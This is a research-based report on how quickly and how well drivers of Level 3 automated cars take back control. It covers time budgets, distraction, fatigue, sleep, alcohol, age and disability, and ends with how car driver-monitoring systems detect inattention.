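Zhang and colleagues found shorter mean takeover times in more urgent situations and among people who were not holding a device or doing a visual task. Mean times were also shorter for people who had already been through a takeover in the same experiment and for those whose request included a sound or vibration. In one experiment listed in the 2026 review, people watching a video took an average of 2.42 seconds to respond to a purely visual request and 1.88 seconds when it came with a vibration. This supports the regulation's requirement for a second kind of signal.

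Traffic can affect takeover time as much as what the person was doing. In another experiment from the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic added less than 0.2 seconds. Fatigue, alcohol and disability can also affect the response.

### More time, slower response

People tend to take longer when they have longer. The table shows six experiments from the review that tried more than one time budget.

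| Speed (km/h) | Time budgets tested (seconds) | Mean takeover times (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 |
| 110 | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 |
| 97 | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 |
| 72 | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 |
| 64 | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 |
| 60 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 |

In every experiment except the one at 72 km/h, drivers responded more slowly with the longest time budget than with the shortest, but they used little of the extra time. At 60 km/h, raising the budget from 3 to 15 seconds added one second to the mean takeover time. The average driver then had about 12 seconds left to deal with the situation, instead of less than one.

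Takeover time therefore reflects motivation as well as ability, and Zhang and colleagues called for more research on this distinction. An experiment with a 4-second budget shows how fast people can respond when they must, so it probably underestimates how long they take in a car that gives them 10 seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint also describe tight budgets as a cause of over-reactions and poor driving after the takeover.

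A time budget can also be too long. If nothing visible happens for some time after the request, people may treat it as a false alarm. The review proposes a curve on which outcomes improve as the budget grows past the takeover time, peak, and then slowly decline. Nobody has yet measured that curve, and most of the proposed decline comes from inefficiency and discomfort rather than worse driving. In one study, older people preferred a 45-second budget to a 15-second one. The safety argument against long budgets is therefore weak unless people begin to ignore requests.

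### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 metres a second, so an obstacle 10 seconds away is 361 metres ahead. Suppose the driver has to stop before reaching it, and the car keeps its speed until they brake. The table compares takeover times of 3 and 7 seconds. Hard braking means a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, and moderate braking means 4, the normal upper limit for a minimal risk manoeuvre under Regulation 157.

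| | Takeover after 3 seconds | Takeover after 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking | 108 m | 253 m |
| Distance left | 253 m | 108 m |
| Result of hard braking (needs 82 m) | Stops with 171 m to spare | Stops with 27 m to spare |
| Result of moderate braking (needs 163 m) | Stops with 90 m to spare | Hits the obstacle at about 75 km/h |

The slower driver has used 70 percent of the available time and can still stop, but only by braking hard with traffic behind. To stop safely, a driver must start braking within 7.7 seconds of the request if braking hard, or within 5.5 seconds if braking moderately. A driver who spends the first few seconds after taking over deciding whether to brake may miss both limits.

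Taking seven seconds to take over is slow but not extremely rare. In one experiment in the 2026 review, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times were normally distributed, about 3 in 100 would have taken more than 7 seconds. Takeover times are usually skewed toward longer values, which would make the true share larger. The takeover was not urgent, so some of these drivers may not have hurried.

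A car that complies with Regulation 157 should do better than this example, because it must brake for an obstacle it detects even if the person does nothing. For a planned event, it must give more than 10 seconds' notice at this speed. Ten seconds of driving followed by a stop at 4 metres per second squared takes 524 metres, so unless the car slows earlier, it must issue the request more than half a kilometre before the exit. The example describes the risk more accurately when the car misjudges an obstacle or fails to detect it.

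### Situational awareness and spare capacity

Two people with the same time budget may differ in how much they know about the traffic, or in how much mental effort they can spare for it. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) investigates which matters more. It defines spare capacity as a person's ability to do a task minus what the task demands, so a skilled driver on an empty road has plenty.

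In one simulator study, 57 drivers each attempted nine takeovers on a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. The researchers varied the amount of traffic and the difficulty of a memory task that kept the drivers busy. Seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash ahead, three beeps and a text message told the drivers to take over. They had to press a button for manual mode, change lanes around the crash and hand control back to the car. The researchers kept 466 takeovers for analysis.

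They measured awareness and capacity through questionnaires and eye tracking, then tested how much adding each one improved a statistical model based only on drivers' characteristics, such as age, experience and driving style. Adding awareness reduced the model's error by 9.2 percent in predicting when drivers pressed the button and by 9.7 percent in predicting when they first looked at the road. Adding capacity instead made no significant difference to either prediction. Capacity was more useful for predicting takeover time, reducing the error by 11.8 percent, compared with 5.6 percent for awareness. Once the model included capacity, adding awareness did not significantly improve it further. Capacity was also about twice as useful as awareness for predicting how much risk drivers felt they had run.

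These results fit the distinction between touching the controls and being ready to drive. Alert drivers press the button promptly, but how soon they make a considered manoeuvre depends more on whether they have effort to spare. Drivers with longer takeover times also spent longer checking their side mirrors, which may be a good reason for some of the delays.

The study is weaker evidence of what a car could predict, because drivers rated the difficulty of each takeover after completing it. Someone who had just struggled would be likely to call the takeover demanding, so some of the link between capacity and performance may come from performance affecting the ratings. The drivers also judged whether they had been given enough time, and neither awareness nor capacity improved predictions of those judgements over the model that used driver characteristics alone.

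### From the simulator to the road

Much of what researchers know about takeovers comes from simulators, where drivers face no physical danger. Liang, Calvert and van Lint contrast the 2.72-second average takeover time in the earlier meta-analysis with an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

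On those figures, people take over more than twice as fast on real roads as in simulators. But cars under test usually carry trained drivers whose job is to watch the road, whereas a Level 3 owner may be looking up from a film. The comparison therefore doesn't show that simulators overstate how long ordinary people take, and takeover times measured in one setting can't safely be applied to another.

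Some features of simulator experiments probably make people respond faster than they would on the road. In the study by Liang, Kästle and colleagues, the request came 30 to 60 seconds into each session. Participants knew it was coming, had practised beforehand and had instructions to respond at once. By the ninth takeover they had also done eight others, and the meta-analysis linked earlier takeover experience to quicker responses. An owner, by contrast, may use a Level 3 system for weeks without an urgent request. Other features of the experiments could slow responses, because people in no danger have less reason to hurry and cannot feel the car move in a fixed simulator.

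Road layout also affects response times. The same experiment issued requests only on straight roads, to limit simulator sickness. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which people on curves responded more slowly to urgent signals than to non-urgent ones.

Simulator studies are probably more reliable for comparing conditions than for measuring exactly how long drivers take to respond. If adding a vibration speeds people up in a simulator, it is likely to speed them up in a car, even if the times themselves differ. Those times need checking against the response times of owners who were not expecting a request. Regulation 157 may eventually make that possible, because it requires every approved system to carry a recorder that stores its interactions with the driver.

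### Whether one time budget can suit everyone

Researchers often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, more by convention than because of evidence. In an influential 2013 experiment, drivers given 7 seconds still had a poor grasp of their surroundings, and later researchers doubted that it would be enough for most people in real takeovers. Another study found 7 seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. Recommended times in the 2026 review range from 5 to 15 seconds.

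Liang, Calvert and van Lint propose that the car predict how long a particular driver needs in the current situation, then add a buffer for understanding the scene and manoeuvring. They subtract typical takeover times from recommended time budgets and get an average buffer of 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The comparison is useful because it shows that most of the time a driver needs comes after the moment that most studies measure. But 6 seconds is a shaky estimate of the ideal buffer. In eight of the eleven studies in their table, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the average partly reflects how long a budget researchers chose to test.

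Adaptation also depends on good predictions. In the simulator study, the best model's predictions of takeover time were off by 0.88 seconds on average, compared with 1.01 seconds for the model that used only the drivers' characteristics. The best model used questionnaire answers that no car would have when issuing a request. An average error under a second is tolerable with a 6-second buffer, but takeover times are hardest to predict for the slowest drivers, who are also most at risk from an error.

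Gomaa and colleagues tested giving drivers 4, 8 and 12 seconds to take over in simulated town and country driving. They suggest allowing more time for harmless takeovers in complicated surroundings, and less for hazards in simple surroundings. A car can make such choices only if it detects the problem early enough. At 130 km/h, a car that detects fallen cargo 150 metres ahead is about 4 seconds away from it.

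Slowing down gives every driver more time, including those whose needs the car has misjudged. Regulation 157 allows the car to reduce speed as soon as it asks the driver to take over. In the example of the obstacle 361 metres ahead, a car that slows gently from that moment, by 2 metres per second squared, is down to about 80 km/h after 7 seconds, with 157 metres left. A driver who then brakes moderately stops with 96 metres to spare. If the car had held its speed for those 7 seconds, the same braking would have left it hitting the obstacle at 75 km/h. But a car that slows on a motorway for no visible reason is a hazard to the traffic behind, particularly if many of its requests turn out to be unnecessary.

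## What distraction, fatigue, alcohol, age and disability do to a takeover

A car that slows down after a takeover request gives its driver more time, but how much this helps depends on the driver's condition. Someone who has been reading can usually work out what the traffic is doing within seconds. Someone who was asleep may need minutes, and the extra time is too short for a drunk driver to sober up.

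The driver's condition also affects which part of the takeover goes wrong. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) treats a driver's gaze, understanding of the traffic, intention to step in and ability to steer and brake as separate parts of readiness that develop at different rates. A driver may therefore respond quickly without understanding the traffic, or understand it but steer badly.

### The attentive driver

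The baseline is a driver who is sober, rested and watching the road. In one experiment from the 2026 review by Liang and colleagues, young and old drivers had 7 seconds to take over at 120 km/h. In light traffic, with no other task, the young drivers took 2.58 seconds on average and the old drivers took 2.41. Both groups then had about four and a half seconds left to brake or change lanes.

Takeover times understate the value of attention because they are measured from the car's request. A driver who is already watching the road may have seen a lane closure before then. Attention doesn't guarantee a good response, though, as the crashes in Victor and colleagues' track test showed.

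### Distraction

A task can occupy a driver's mind, eyes or hands. A hands-free call mostly occupies the mind, while typing a message on a phone occupies all three.

Mental tasks have little effect on takeover time. The experiment at 120 km/h also included drivers who were having a phone conversation, in light, medium and heavy traffic. The conversation added 0.15 seconds on average across both age groups and all three traffic levels. Among old drivers in medium traffic, those on the phone were slightly faster. Going from light to heavy traffic added 0.9 to 1.0 seconds in every group. At that speed, a car travels about 5 metres in the time added by the conversation and 30 metres or more in the time added by heavy traffic.

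Another experiment in the review compared seven combinations of visual, audible and vibrating alerts. With every combination, people watching a video took over faster than people on the phone, by about 0.2 seconds on average. This is surprising, because drivers can't see the road while doing a visual task. Perhaps it is easier to abandon a film than to break off a conversation. The type of visual task may not matter much. *Understanding take-over performance of high crash risk drivers during conditionally automated driving* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2020) found that reading the news and watching a video had similar effects in a simulator. Drivers with a high crash risk also braked later than those with a lower risk, so some of the differences between drivers were there before the task began.

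These results concern the driver's first response, but visual distraction probably harms driving mostly after that. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people who were reading glanced at the road less often than people doing listening tasks, and then took over more slowly and less steadily.

UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, measured how long drivers took to understand what was happening around them. Its *Tiredness and level 3* reports that alert drivers absorbed in a task that used their eyes, minds and hands were about as slow as tired drivers with nothing to do, although the tired drivers looked at the road sooner. It took 12 to 15 seconds for 90 percent of the tired drivers to look at a mirror and the speedometer. This was up to 6 seconds longer than it took drivers who had been in manual control all along, and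 a car at 120 km/h covers 200 metres in 6 seconds.

A glance at the speedometer is only a rough sign that a driver understands the situation, since a driver who keeps watching the car ahead in heavy rain may be acting sensibly. Even so, the two kinds of measurement together suggest that, in a requested takeover, an attentive driver first responds a few tenths of a second sooner than an inattentive one and knows what the traffic is doing several seconds sooner.

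Holding a phone delays a takeover because the driver has to put it down before gripping the wheel properly. This fits the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, in which people holding a device took longer to take over. A mounted phone leaves the hands free and may sit closer to the driver's line of sight, but it draws the eyes and mind away from the road just as a handheld one does. A mount should therefore help drivers reach the controls sooner, but do little to help them understand what is happening on the road. The meta-analysis doesn't test this directly, because people who hold devices in experiments also tend to be doing different tasks from people who don't. A better experiment would have drivers read the same message on the same phone, once in the hand and once in a mount.

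### When the situation matters more than the task

Azimi and colleagues published the most direct comparison of hazard and mental load in July 2026. They put 38 licensed drivers, with an average age of 28, in a driving simulator. During the automated part of each drive, participants had nothing to do, held a conversation, or took the 2-back memory test, comparing each item they heard with the one two places earlier. A voice then asked them to take control. The hazard ahead was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped, or a crashed or stationary vehicle blocking the left lane. Each driver faced all six combinations of activity and hazard.

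The researchers timed the manoeuvre from the driver's first steering or pedal input until the car had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard. The table gives the durations that their statistical model implies.

| Hazard | No task | Conversation | Memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 15.1 s | 14.6 s | 15.1 s |
| Crashed vehicle | 8.6 s | 7.7 s | 9.0 s |

Drivers with no task took about 6.5 seconds longer to deal with the pedestrian than with the crashed vehicle. They also braked harder for the pedestrian, at an average of 3.3 metres per second squared compared with 2.1, and their speed varied more. Neither mental task significantly changed how long drivers took. Azimi and colleagues conclude that the situation affects what drivers do in a takeover far more than secondary mental tasks do, and suggest that cars could give earlier or more urgent warnings for moving hazards.

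The conclusion is plausible, and it fits the large effect of traffic in the experiment at 120 km/h. But some of the 6.5 seconds may come from how the researchers defined the end of the manoeuvre. It ended when a driver steering around the crashed vehicle crossed the lane line, but a driver braking for the pedestrian had to come to a complete stop. The pedestrian also consistently came earlier in the session, so drivers had more practice by the time they met the crash. Timing started at the first input, so the study cannot show whether conversation or the memory test delayed that input.

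The result for mental tasks is also less precise than the table suggests. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 2.8 seconds faster to 2.0 seconds slower for conversation, and from 2.4 seconds faster to 2.5 seconds slower for the memory test, so a delay of a second or two could have gone undetected. None of the tasks involved looking at or handling a device, so the study provides no evidence that texting is harmless.

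The researchers also measured the drivers' state. To their surprise, drivers rated takeovers after the memory test as less mentally demanding than takeovers after doing nothing. They also showed fewer of the brief rises in skin conductance that accompany arousal, and in some conditions less activity at the front of the brain. Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching an automated car is itself a strain, and that a light, structured task might keep drivers in a steadier state. The skin measurements support this only weakly, because the number of rises per minute did not change significantly and the lower totals may simply reflect shorter recordings.

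### Drowsiness

There is better evidence that having nothing to do makes drivers sleepy. In their review, Liang and colleagues define drowsiness as a strong inclination to sleep, and fatigue as a broader exhaustion that can come from hard mental work or from long, monotonous monitoring. A fatigued driver isn't necessarily drowsy, but fatigue can turn into drowsiness if it continues.

*Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* compared an automated drive with a manual one among people keeping their usual sleep schedules. Participants felt sleepier when supervising the automation, drifted into sleep more often, reacted more slowly and had more lapses of attention. The likely explanation, as the title suggests, is that many people are short of sleep without noticing, and steering keeps them alert enough to hide it.

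UDV's 2016 experiment, in a simulator at the Technical University of Braunschweig, tested how drowsiness affects a takeover. It had 60 participants aged 18 to 87. Half had slept for less than five hours on average and drove in the evening, while the others had slept for nearly eight hours and drove in the daytime. Half of each group used a Level 3 system and half drove manually. Trained observers watched the drivers' faces on camera for signs such as yawning and slow eyelid closures. They triggered the takeover for the short sleepers when they judged the driver moderately tired, and for the others after about an hour.

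The car was travelling at 120 km/h when heavy rain began, and the car asked the driver to take over. Five seconds later, the vehicle ahead braked sharply to 80 km/h. Drivers had 10 seconds to switch the automation off before the car began bringing itself to a safe state. The table shows how long 90 percent of the moderately tired drivers needed for each step.

| Step | Time after the request |
|---|---|
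| First look at the road | 1 s |
| Hands on the wheel, feet at the pedals | 3–4 s |
| Automation switched off | 6–7 s |
| First looks at mirror and speedometer | 12–15 s |

Tired drivers reached for the controls in reasonable time, so drowsiness seems to mainly impair their understanding of the situation. Some still had the automation on when the vehicle ahead braked. Many then took control before checking a mirror or their speed. UN Regulation 157 allows a Level 3 car to begin stopping 10 seconds after its takeover request, when some tired drivers would still have a poor understanding of the situation.

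UDV concludes that with a long enough warning, tired drivers handle the situation about as well as people who have been driving manually, and that 12 to 15 seconds is enough for most. It also recommends that nobody spend more than 15 minutes in a Level 3 car with nothing to do. This advice is based on one scenario with 15 people in each group, and the slowest drivers would need a longer warning.

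Distraction can therefore be useful. UDV suggests keeping Level 3 drivers awake with a task that the car controls and could end when it issues a takeover request. A film on the car's own screen would qualify, though it might also put a tired driver to sleep. Conversation might also help. Feng cites a test-track study in which it changed how sleepy the drivers felt and how engaged they looked, but the study did not settle whether they took over any better. Distracting a Level 2 driver is much riskier, because the system may fail without warning during the task.

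### After sleep

Level 3 drivers must not sleep, but some will. *Misuse or abuse of automation?*, by Wörle and Metz, describes a simulator study of how people adapt to a Level 3 system. Half of the participants fell asleep at some point, and sleep made their takeovers worse.

People who have just woken are groggy and think slowly, a state called sleep inertia. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* describes it as worst immediately after waking. In some studies people recover within minutes, and in others the effects last up to two hours. Earlier sleep loss, waking from deep sleep and waking in the small hours all make it worse. A Level 3 driver who nods off on the way home at night could be affected by all three.

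*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) examines the first moments after waking. The 24 participants, aged 22 to 66, came to a simulator in the evening after being told to sleep no more than four hours the night before. The seat reclined, the car drove itself, and participants had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep. The car then raised the seat, sounded a warning and gave them 30 seconds to take over on a straight, empty road. For the baseline, they stayed awake and listened to a podcast on a shorter drive. Scalp electrodes recorded how deeply each person slept.

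Participants took an average of 16.4 seconds to press the button that returned control to them. This figure seems to include drives in which they stayed awake as well as those in which they slept, so it does not isolate the effect of sleep. Participants also knew they had 30 seconds, and people tend to take longer when they have more time. Still, the average is well beyond the 10 seconds after which a car approved under Regulation 157 may begin to stop.

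When the takeover request woke people from anything deeper than the lightest sleep, their brains were slow to wake fully. The slow brain waves typical of deep sleep were nearly twice as strong during the takeover as in people who had already been awake. In the half minute afterwards, these waves were still about a third stronger, and their hearts beat 9.5 times a minute faster. Tomzig and colleagues attribute this combination to the stress of having to act at once while half asleep. A fast pulse therefore doesn't prove that a driver is awake enough to drive, which matters for any car that uses pulse to judge alertness.

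By 30 to 60 seconds after the takeover, the brain waves and heart rate of drivers who had slept did not differ significantly from those of people who had been awake, but this doesn't mean the drivers had recovered. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic naps in automated driving*, examined the driving itself and found that sleep stage predicted sleep inertia better than nap length. Drivers made more errors after waking from medium or deep sleep. Their takeover times rose most after the lightest sleep, though only ten awakenings came from that stage, and showed only a non-significant upward trend after the deeper stages. A car monitoring only takeover times would have missed the group that went on to drive worst. Naps had benefits, but only after this period of impairment.

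Without time pressure, people take much longer. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues, 2025), nine people woke and took over at their own pace in 33 simulated drives, which took them 1.5 minutes on average and about 3.5 minutes at most. heise online's *Eyes closed in the autonomous car* reports guidance, based on research at the same Fraunhofer institute, that a relaxed person who has closed their eyes but stayed awake is ready after about ten seconds, while a sleeper needs at least two minutes.

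These studies look ahead to Level 4 cars, which could stop safely if the sleeper never responded. Such a car could give two minutes' notice of a motorway exit on its route, but not of a load that has just fallen from a lorry, because at 130 km/h it covers more than 4 kilometres in that time. Airlines face the same problem with napping pilots, and Tomzig and colleagues cite aviation guidelines that keep a pilot off duty for 15 to 20 minutes after a nap. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, a first officer returned to duty less than a minute after waking, and seven passengers were injured in the incident that followed.

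### Alcohol and drugs

People may be tempted to drive after drinking if their car has Level 3 automation, because being on call to take over sounds less demanding than driving. Little research has examined how well they would take over. A review from the Mineta Transportation Institute in California covered 53 articles on alcohol and driving and classed only two as studies of automated driving. One of those was probably misclassified, because the "automated" performance it measured was lane keeping and speed control, which seems to mean the driver's own practised habits.

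The other, *Effect of different alcohol levels on take-over performance in conditionally automated driving* (Wiedemann, Naujoks and colleagues, 2018), is a simulator experiment that tested 36 drivers with a placebo and with blood alcohol concentrations of 0.05 and 0.08 percent. The drivers did a simple task while the car drove itself, then dealt with seven kinds of takeover, each announced by a spoken "take over" and a picture of hands gripping a wheel.

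At a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent, drivers took significantly longer to resume driving. They also controlled their speed and position on the road less well. At 0.05 percent, average performance was worse on a few measures, but the differences could have been due to chance. Because the study had only 36 participants, this result is weak evidence that 0.05 percent is safe.

Alcohol may affect reaction time and control of the car at different doses. In the study of practised habits, which tested concentrations up to 0.08 percent, alcohol affected lane keeping more than braking reactions or the number of crashes. The Mineta Transportation Institute also cites experiments in ordinary driving that found steering errors at concentrations as low as 0.02 percent. In other experiments, drivers who had been drinking braked late and then pressed the pedal harder to make up for it, or steered too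 sharply around a hazard. An urgent takeover also calls for braking or steering around a hazard, so a drunk driver might respond to the request in time and still lose control of the car.

A longer time budget would allow for a drunk driver's slow response but not for poor control of the car. The body clears alcohol at very roughly 0.015 percentage points an hour, so a driver at 0.08 percent would need about five hours to become sober. Drivers can't be relied on to judge whether they are fit to drive, because people who have been drinking tend to underestimate their blood alcohol level. Alcohol also makes people drowsy, and an uneventful automated drive would probably add to that. Wiedemann and colleagues kept their drivers occupied, so they did not test the combination.

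There is little evidence on how drugs affect takeovers, and they need separate experiments. A sedating medicine would probably act much like fatigue, delaying the driver's response and understanding. A stimulant might keep someone awake while leaving their judgement impaired. Researchers can't simply reuse the method of the alcohol studies for cannabis, because the blood concentration of its active ingredient is a poor measure of impairment.

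### Age

Older drivers do not always take over more slowly. In the experiment at 120 km/h, they were on average about 0.15 seconds faster than young drivers across the six combinations of traffic and phone use, but the difference was not significant. In another experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, drivers had been reading and the takeover was not urgent. Older drivers took 4.33 seconds and young drivers took 3.61.

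The two results may be compatible. Older drivers could take longer to put down a book and change posture, while a driver who already has free hands and a view of the road has less to do. Urgency may matter too, since an older driver with plenty of time might choose to be careful. Selection could also explain the difference, because older people who volunteer for simulator sessions may be fitter than others their age.

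Age averages are a poor guide to a particular driver. One 75-year-old may have stiff joints and poor night vision, and another may have neither. A stiff neck would slow the driver's check for a free lane but not the first touch of the wheel, so it would not lengthen the measured takeover time. Extra time should help drivers who move or decide more slowly, provided they can see the hazard and work the controls.

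### Lasting disabilities

There appear to be few experiments on how disabled drivers take over. The 28 takeover times that Liang and colleagues detail cover differences in age, task, urgency, traffic and type of alert, but not disability. The likely effects of disability therefore have to be inferred largely from how the alerts and controls work. A disabled person who drives safely in a suitably adapted car may be as fit to take over as anyone else, if the car's designers have allowed for the adaptation.

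Deafness mainly affects whether the driver notices the request. Regulation 157 lets a car start with a visual signal and a sound, and gives it up to 4 seconds to add a signal the driver can feel. A deaf person looking at a phone could miss the first stage, and at 130 km/h the car could cover 144 metres before it vibrated. Vibration from the start would solve most of this. In the experiment with seven kinds of alert, people watching a video took 1.97 seconds with a visual signal and a sound, and 1.88 seconds with a visual signal and a vibration. Replacing the sound with a vibration therefore doesn't seem to slow people down. But the experiment has no separate results for deaf drivers, so the comparison needs repeating with them.

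Some drivers won't feel a vibrating alert. A person with a spinal cord injury may not feel a vibrating seat, and a Level 3 driver whose hands are in their lap won't feel a vibrating steering wheel. A sound or a short jolt of the brakes would be more likely to reach them. A car could let its owner choose the combination of alerts that works for them, as long as it kept a second signal in case one failed.

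Adapted controls change how a driver gets back to the controls in a takeover. Many people who cannot use their legs drive with one hand on a lever that works the brake and accelerator and the other on a knob fixed to the wheel. They have to free both hands before they can steer and brake, whereas someone using pedals can start braking with a phone still in one hand. A mounted screen would therefore help a driver with hand controls more than it helps others. Once both hands are in place, there is no obvious reason for control to be worse, especially if the driver has years of practice.

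The car must also detect what the driver is doing. A system that checks for two hands on the wheel, or a foot near the pedals, could wrongly classify a capable driver as not ready. It could make the opposite mistake with a driver who has a condition that affects thinking, such as early dementia, because that person may grip the wheel promptly without understanding why the car has handed over. Extra time might help a driver who thinks slowly, but it cannot be relied on to help one who no longer understands the request.

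### Sudden incapacity

A seizure, faint or heart attack can remove every ability a driver needs to take over. A time budget suited to a conscious driver will not help, because the driver may still be unable to respond when it ends. Researchers cannot ethically induce such an emergency in an experiment, so they have to rely on crash records or on actors who imitate the behaviour.

Automation could make these emergencies less dangerous. In an ordinary car, an unconscious driver may leave the road within seconds. A Level 3 car can keep its lane and then stop, although under Regulation 157 it may take most of a minute to begin stopping if it detects only that the driver isn't moving. A Level 2 car may also keep its lane for a while, but it is designed for a driver who can correct it.

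A seizure, however, can make a driver's arms or legs stiffen or jerk, and the car might register a hard pull on the wheel or pressure on a pedal as a deliberate takeover. After the seizure, the driver is often confused for some minutes and may try to drive. As with someone waking from deep sleep, the safest response is for the car to keep control until it has finished stopping.

### The states compared

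Effects are relative to an attentive, sober and rested driver unless the table says otherwise.

| State | Step most affected | Size of effect | Strength of evidence | Does more time help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental task | Possibly the decision | About 0.15 s on the first response; no significant change in manoeuvre time | Moderate; simulators, with wide margins of error | Yes, but the need seems small |
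| Visual or manual task | Freeing the hands; understanding traffic | Mirror and speed checks up to about 6 s later than in manual driving | Moderate; weak on handheld versus mounted devices | Yes |
| Drowsiness | Understanding traffic | Similar to a demanding visual and manual task | Moderate; one main experiment with 60 people | Yes; 12–15 s is enough for most |
| Recent sleep | Understanding and control | More driving errors; about 1.5 minutes to take over without time pressure | Moderate; consistent but small simulator studies | Yes, but it may take minutes |
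| Alcohol at 0.08% | Response and control | Significantly slower and less steady | One takeover experiment; many on ordinary driving | Only with the slow response |
| Drugs | Depends on the drug | Unknown for takeovers | Very weak | Depends on the drug |
| Older age | Moving from another task to the controls | From none to about 0.7 s | Mixed | Probably |
| Lasting disability | Noticing the alert or reaching the controls | Unknown; varies by person | Very weak | Sometimes; suitable alerts and controls matter more |
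| Sudden incapacity | Every step | Total while it lasts | Clear from the condition itself, not from experiments | No; the car has to stop |

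## How cars check whether the driver is attentive

A car can adjust for a distracted, tired or drunk driver only if it detects the problem. Driver monitoring systems, the sensors and software meant to do this, all work in roughly the same way. A sensor measures something about the driver, such as the direction of gaze, and software compares the measurement with a threshold, often a number of seconds. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the car warns the driver. If the driver ignores several warnings, the car may slow down or stop, and some cars then disable driver assistance for a time. Any of these steps can fail. In two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise in 2024, the weak point was the threshold in one and the measurement in the other.

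### Hands, head and eyes

The cheapest method relies on steering torque, the twisting force a driver applies to the wheel. Power steering already measures this force, so the carmaker mostly needs to add software. But torque is a poor sign of attention. A driver who rests a hand on the wheel without turning it may get a warning, as often happened to the Tesla drivers in the IIHS study. A driver can also read a phone and avoid warnings by tugging the wheel now and then, and a weight attached to the wheel can imitate a hand. The first fatal partial-automation crash that the NTSB investigated involved a Tesla near Williston, Florida, in 2016. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected torque from the driver for 25 seconds of that time.

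Touch sensors in the steering wheel rim respond to contact rather than force, so they don't falsely warn a driver whose hand is resting on the wheel. But they detect only where the hands are, and holding the wheel did not reduce crashes in Victor and colleagues' track test. Neither touch sensors nor force sensors can be the main check in a hands-free system.

Cameras measure something closer to attention. In the Ford Mustang Mach-E, a camera on top of the steering column faces the driver. Software uses the driver's eyes and head position to work out where the driver is looking, then assigns the gaze to one of several zones, including the windscreen, the central screen, the instruments, the side windows and the footwells. The driver counts as attentive only when looking at the windscreen zone. Measurement error can put a gaze near the boundary between two zones in the wrong one. The NTSB allowed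 for an error of up to 4.1 degrees, which is about 6.6 centimetres at the lower edge of the windscreen.

Head position is easier to track than gaze, particularly in difficult light, but a driver can look down at a phone while barely moving their head. More cameras can capture some of what a single camera misses. *Driver-Net* (Rezaei and Azarmi, 2025) used three in the University of Leeds driving simulator to judge whether a Level 3 driver was ready to take over. The front camera tracked the head, the side camera tracked posture and objects near the hands, and one behind the shoulder tracked the hands relative to the wheel. The software combined these measurements over time and classed the driver as ready or not ready, with up to 95.8 percent accuracy. Drivers in the study typically took more than 1.6 seconds to turn from another task to driving, so a single frame could easily be misleading.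 Nobody has shown that the system is as accurate on the road, with strong sunlight, winter coats and drivers who aren't taking part in an experiment.

### From a glance to braking

The Mach-E's warning sequence in BlueCruise starts when the driver has looked away from the road continuously for five seconds.

| Stage | What the car does |
|---|---|
| After 5 seconds, if the driver is looking at the instruments | Shows a warning on the instrument display |
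| After 5 seconds, if the driver is looking anywhere else off the road | Shows the warning and sounds a chime |
| After 8 seconds, if the first warning was visual only | Adds the chime |
| If the driver still doesn't look up | Sounds a continuous alert and adds one the driver can feel |
| If that fails too | Brakes to about 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines |

At 120 km/h, the car covers 167 metres before the first warning. Ford also set the timer to restart whenever the system detected a glance at the road, even one lasting 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore look at the central screen for four seconds at a time, glancing up briefly in between, and never get a warning.

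BlueCruise also has a hands-required mode, which works on more roads. It monitors gaze and steering torque, and gives the first hands-off warning after 15 seconds without torque.

### Missed lapses and false alarms

Warning drivers after a shorter time looking away catches more lapses, but it also produces more warnings for drivers who are checking a mirror or a junction. Drivers who get too many of these unnecessary warnings may stop taking the system seriously or stop using it.

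*NHTSA's DrIIVE Program* (Brown, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for this trade-off. It reissues work first published in 2022 for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Drivers in a simulator did tasks on a screen near the centre console, and software tried to detect second by second whether they were distracted. To establish when drivers were actually distracted, the researchers used an eye tracker and a running count of time spent looking away. The count rose while the driver looked away and fell at the same rate after the driver looked back. The researchers classed the driver as distracted when the count reached two seconds, and they excluded glances at the mirrors.

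The software did not have the eye tracker's data. One version used signals from the car, such as steering, and information about the road. Another also used head position. Drivers seem to have been distracted about 7 percent of the time, judging from the published error rates. The table applies the error rates to 1,000 seconds of driving, with the driver distracted for 70 of them.

| Version | Distracted seconds caught | Distracted seconds missed | Attentive seconds wrongly flagged |
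|---|---|---|---|
| Car and road signals, each second alone | 27 | 43 | 56 |
| Same signals, taking recent seconds into account | 39 | 31 | 93 |
| Head position added, taking recent seconds into account | 49 | 21 | 47 |

When the software took the recent past into account, it caught 12 more distracted seconds but also raised 37 more false alarms. Adding head position helped it catch more distracted seconds with fewer false alarms, because this gave it better information instead of moving the threshold. Even the best version missed 30 percent of the distracted seconds, and about half of its alarms were false.

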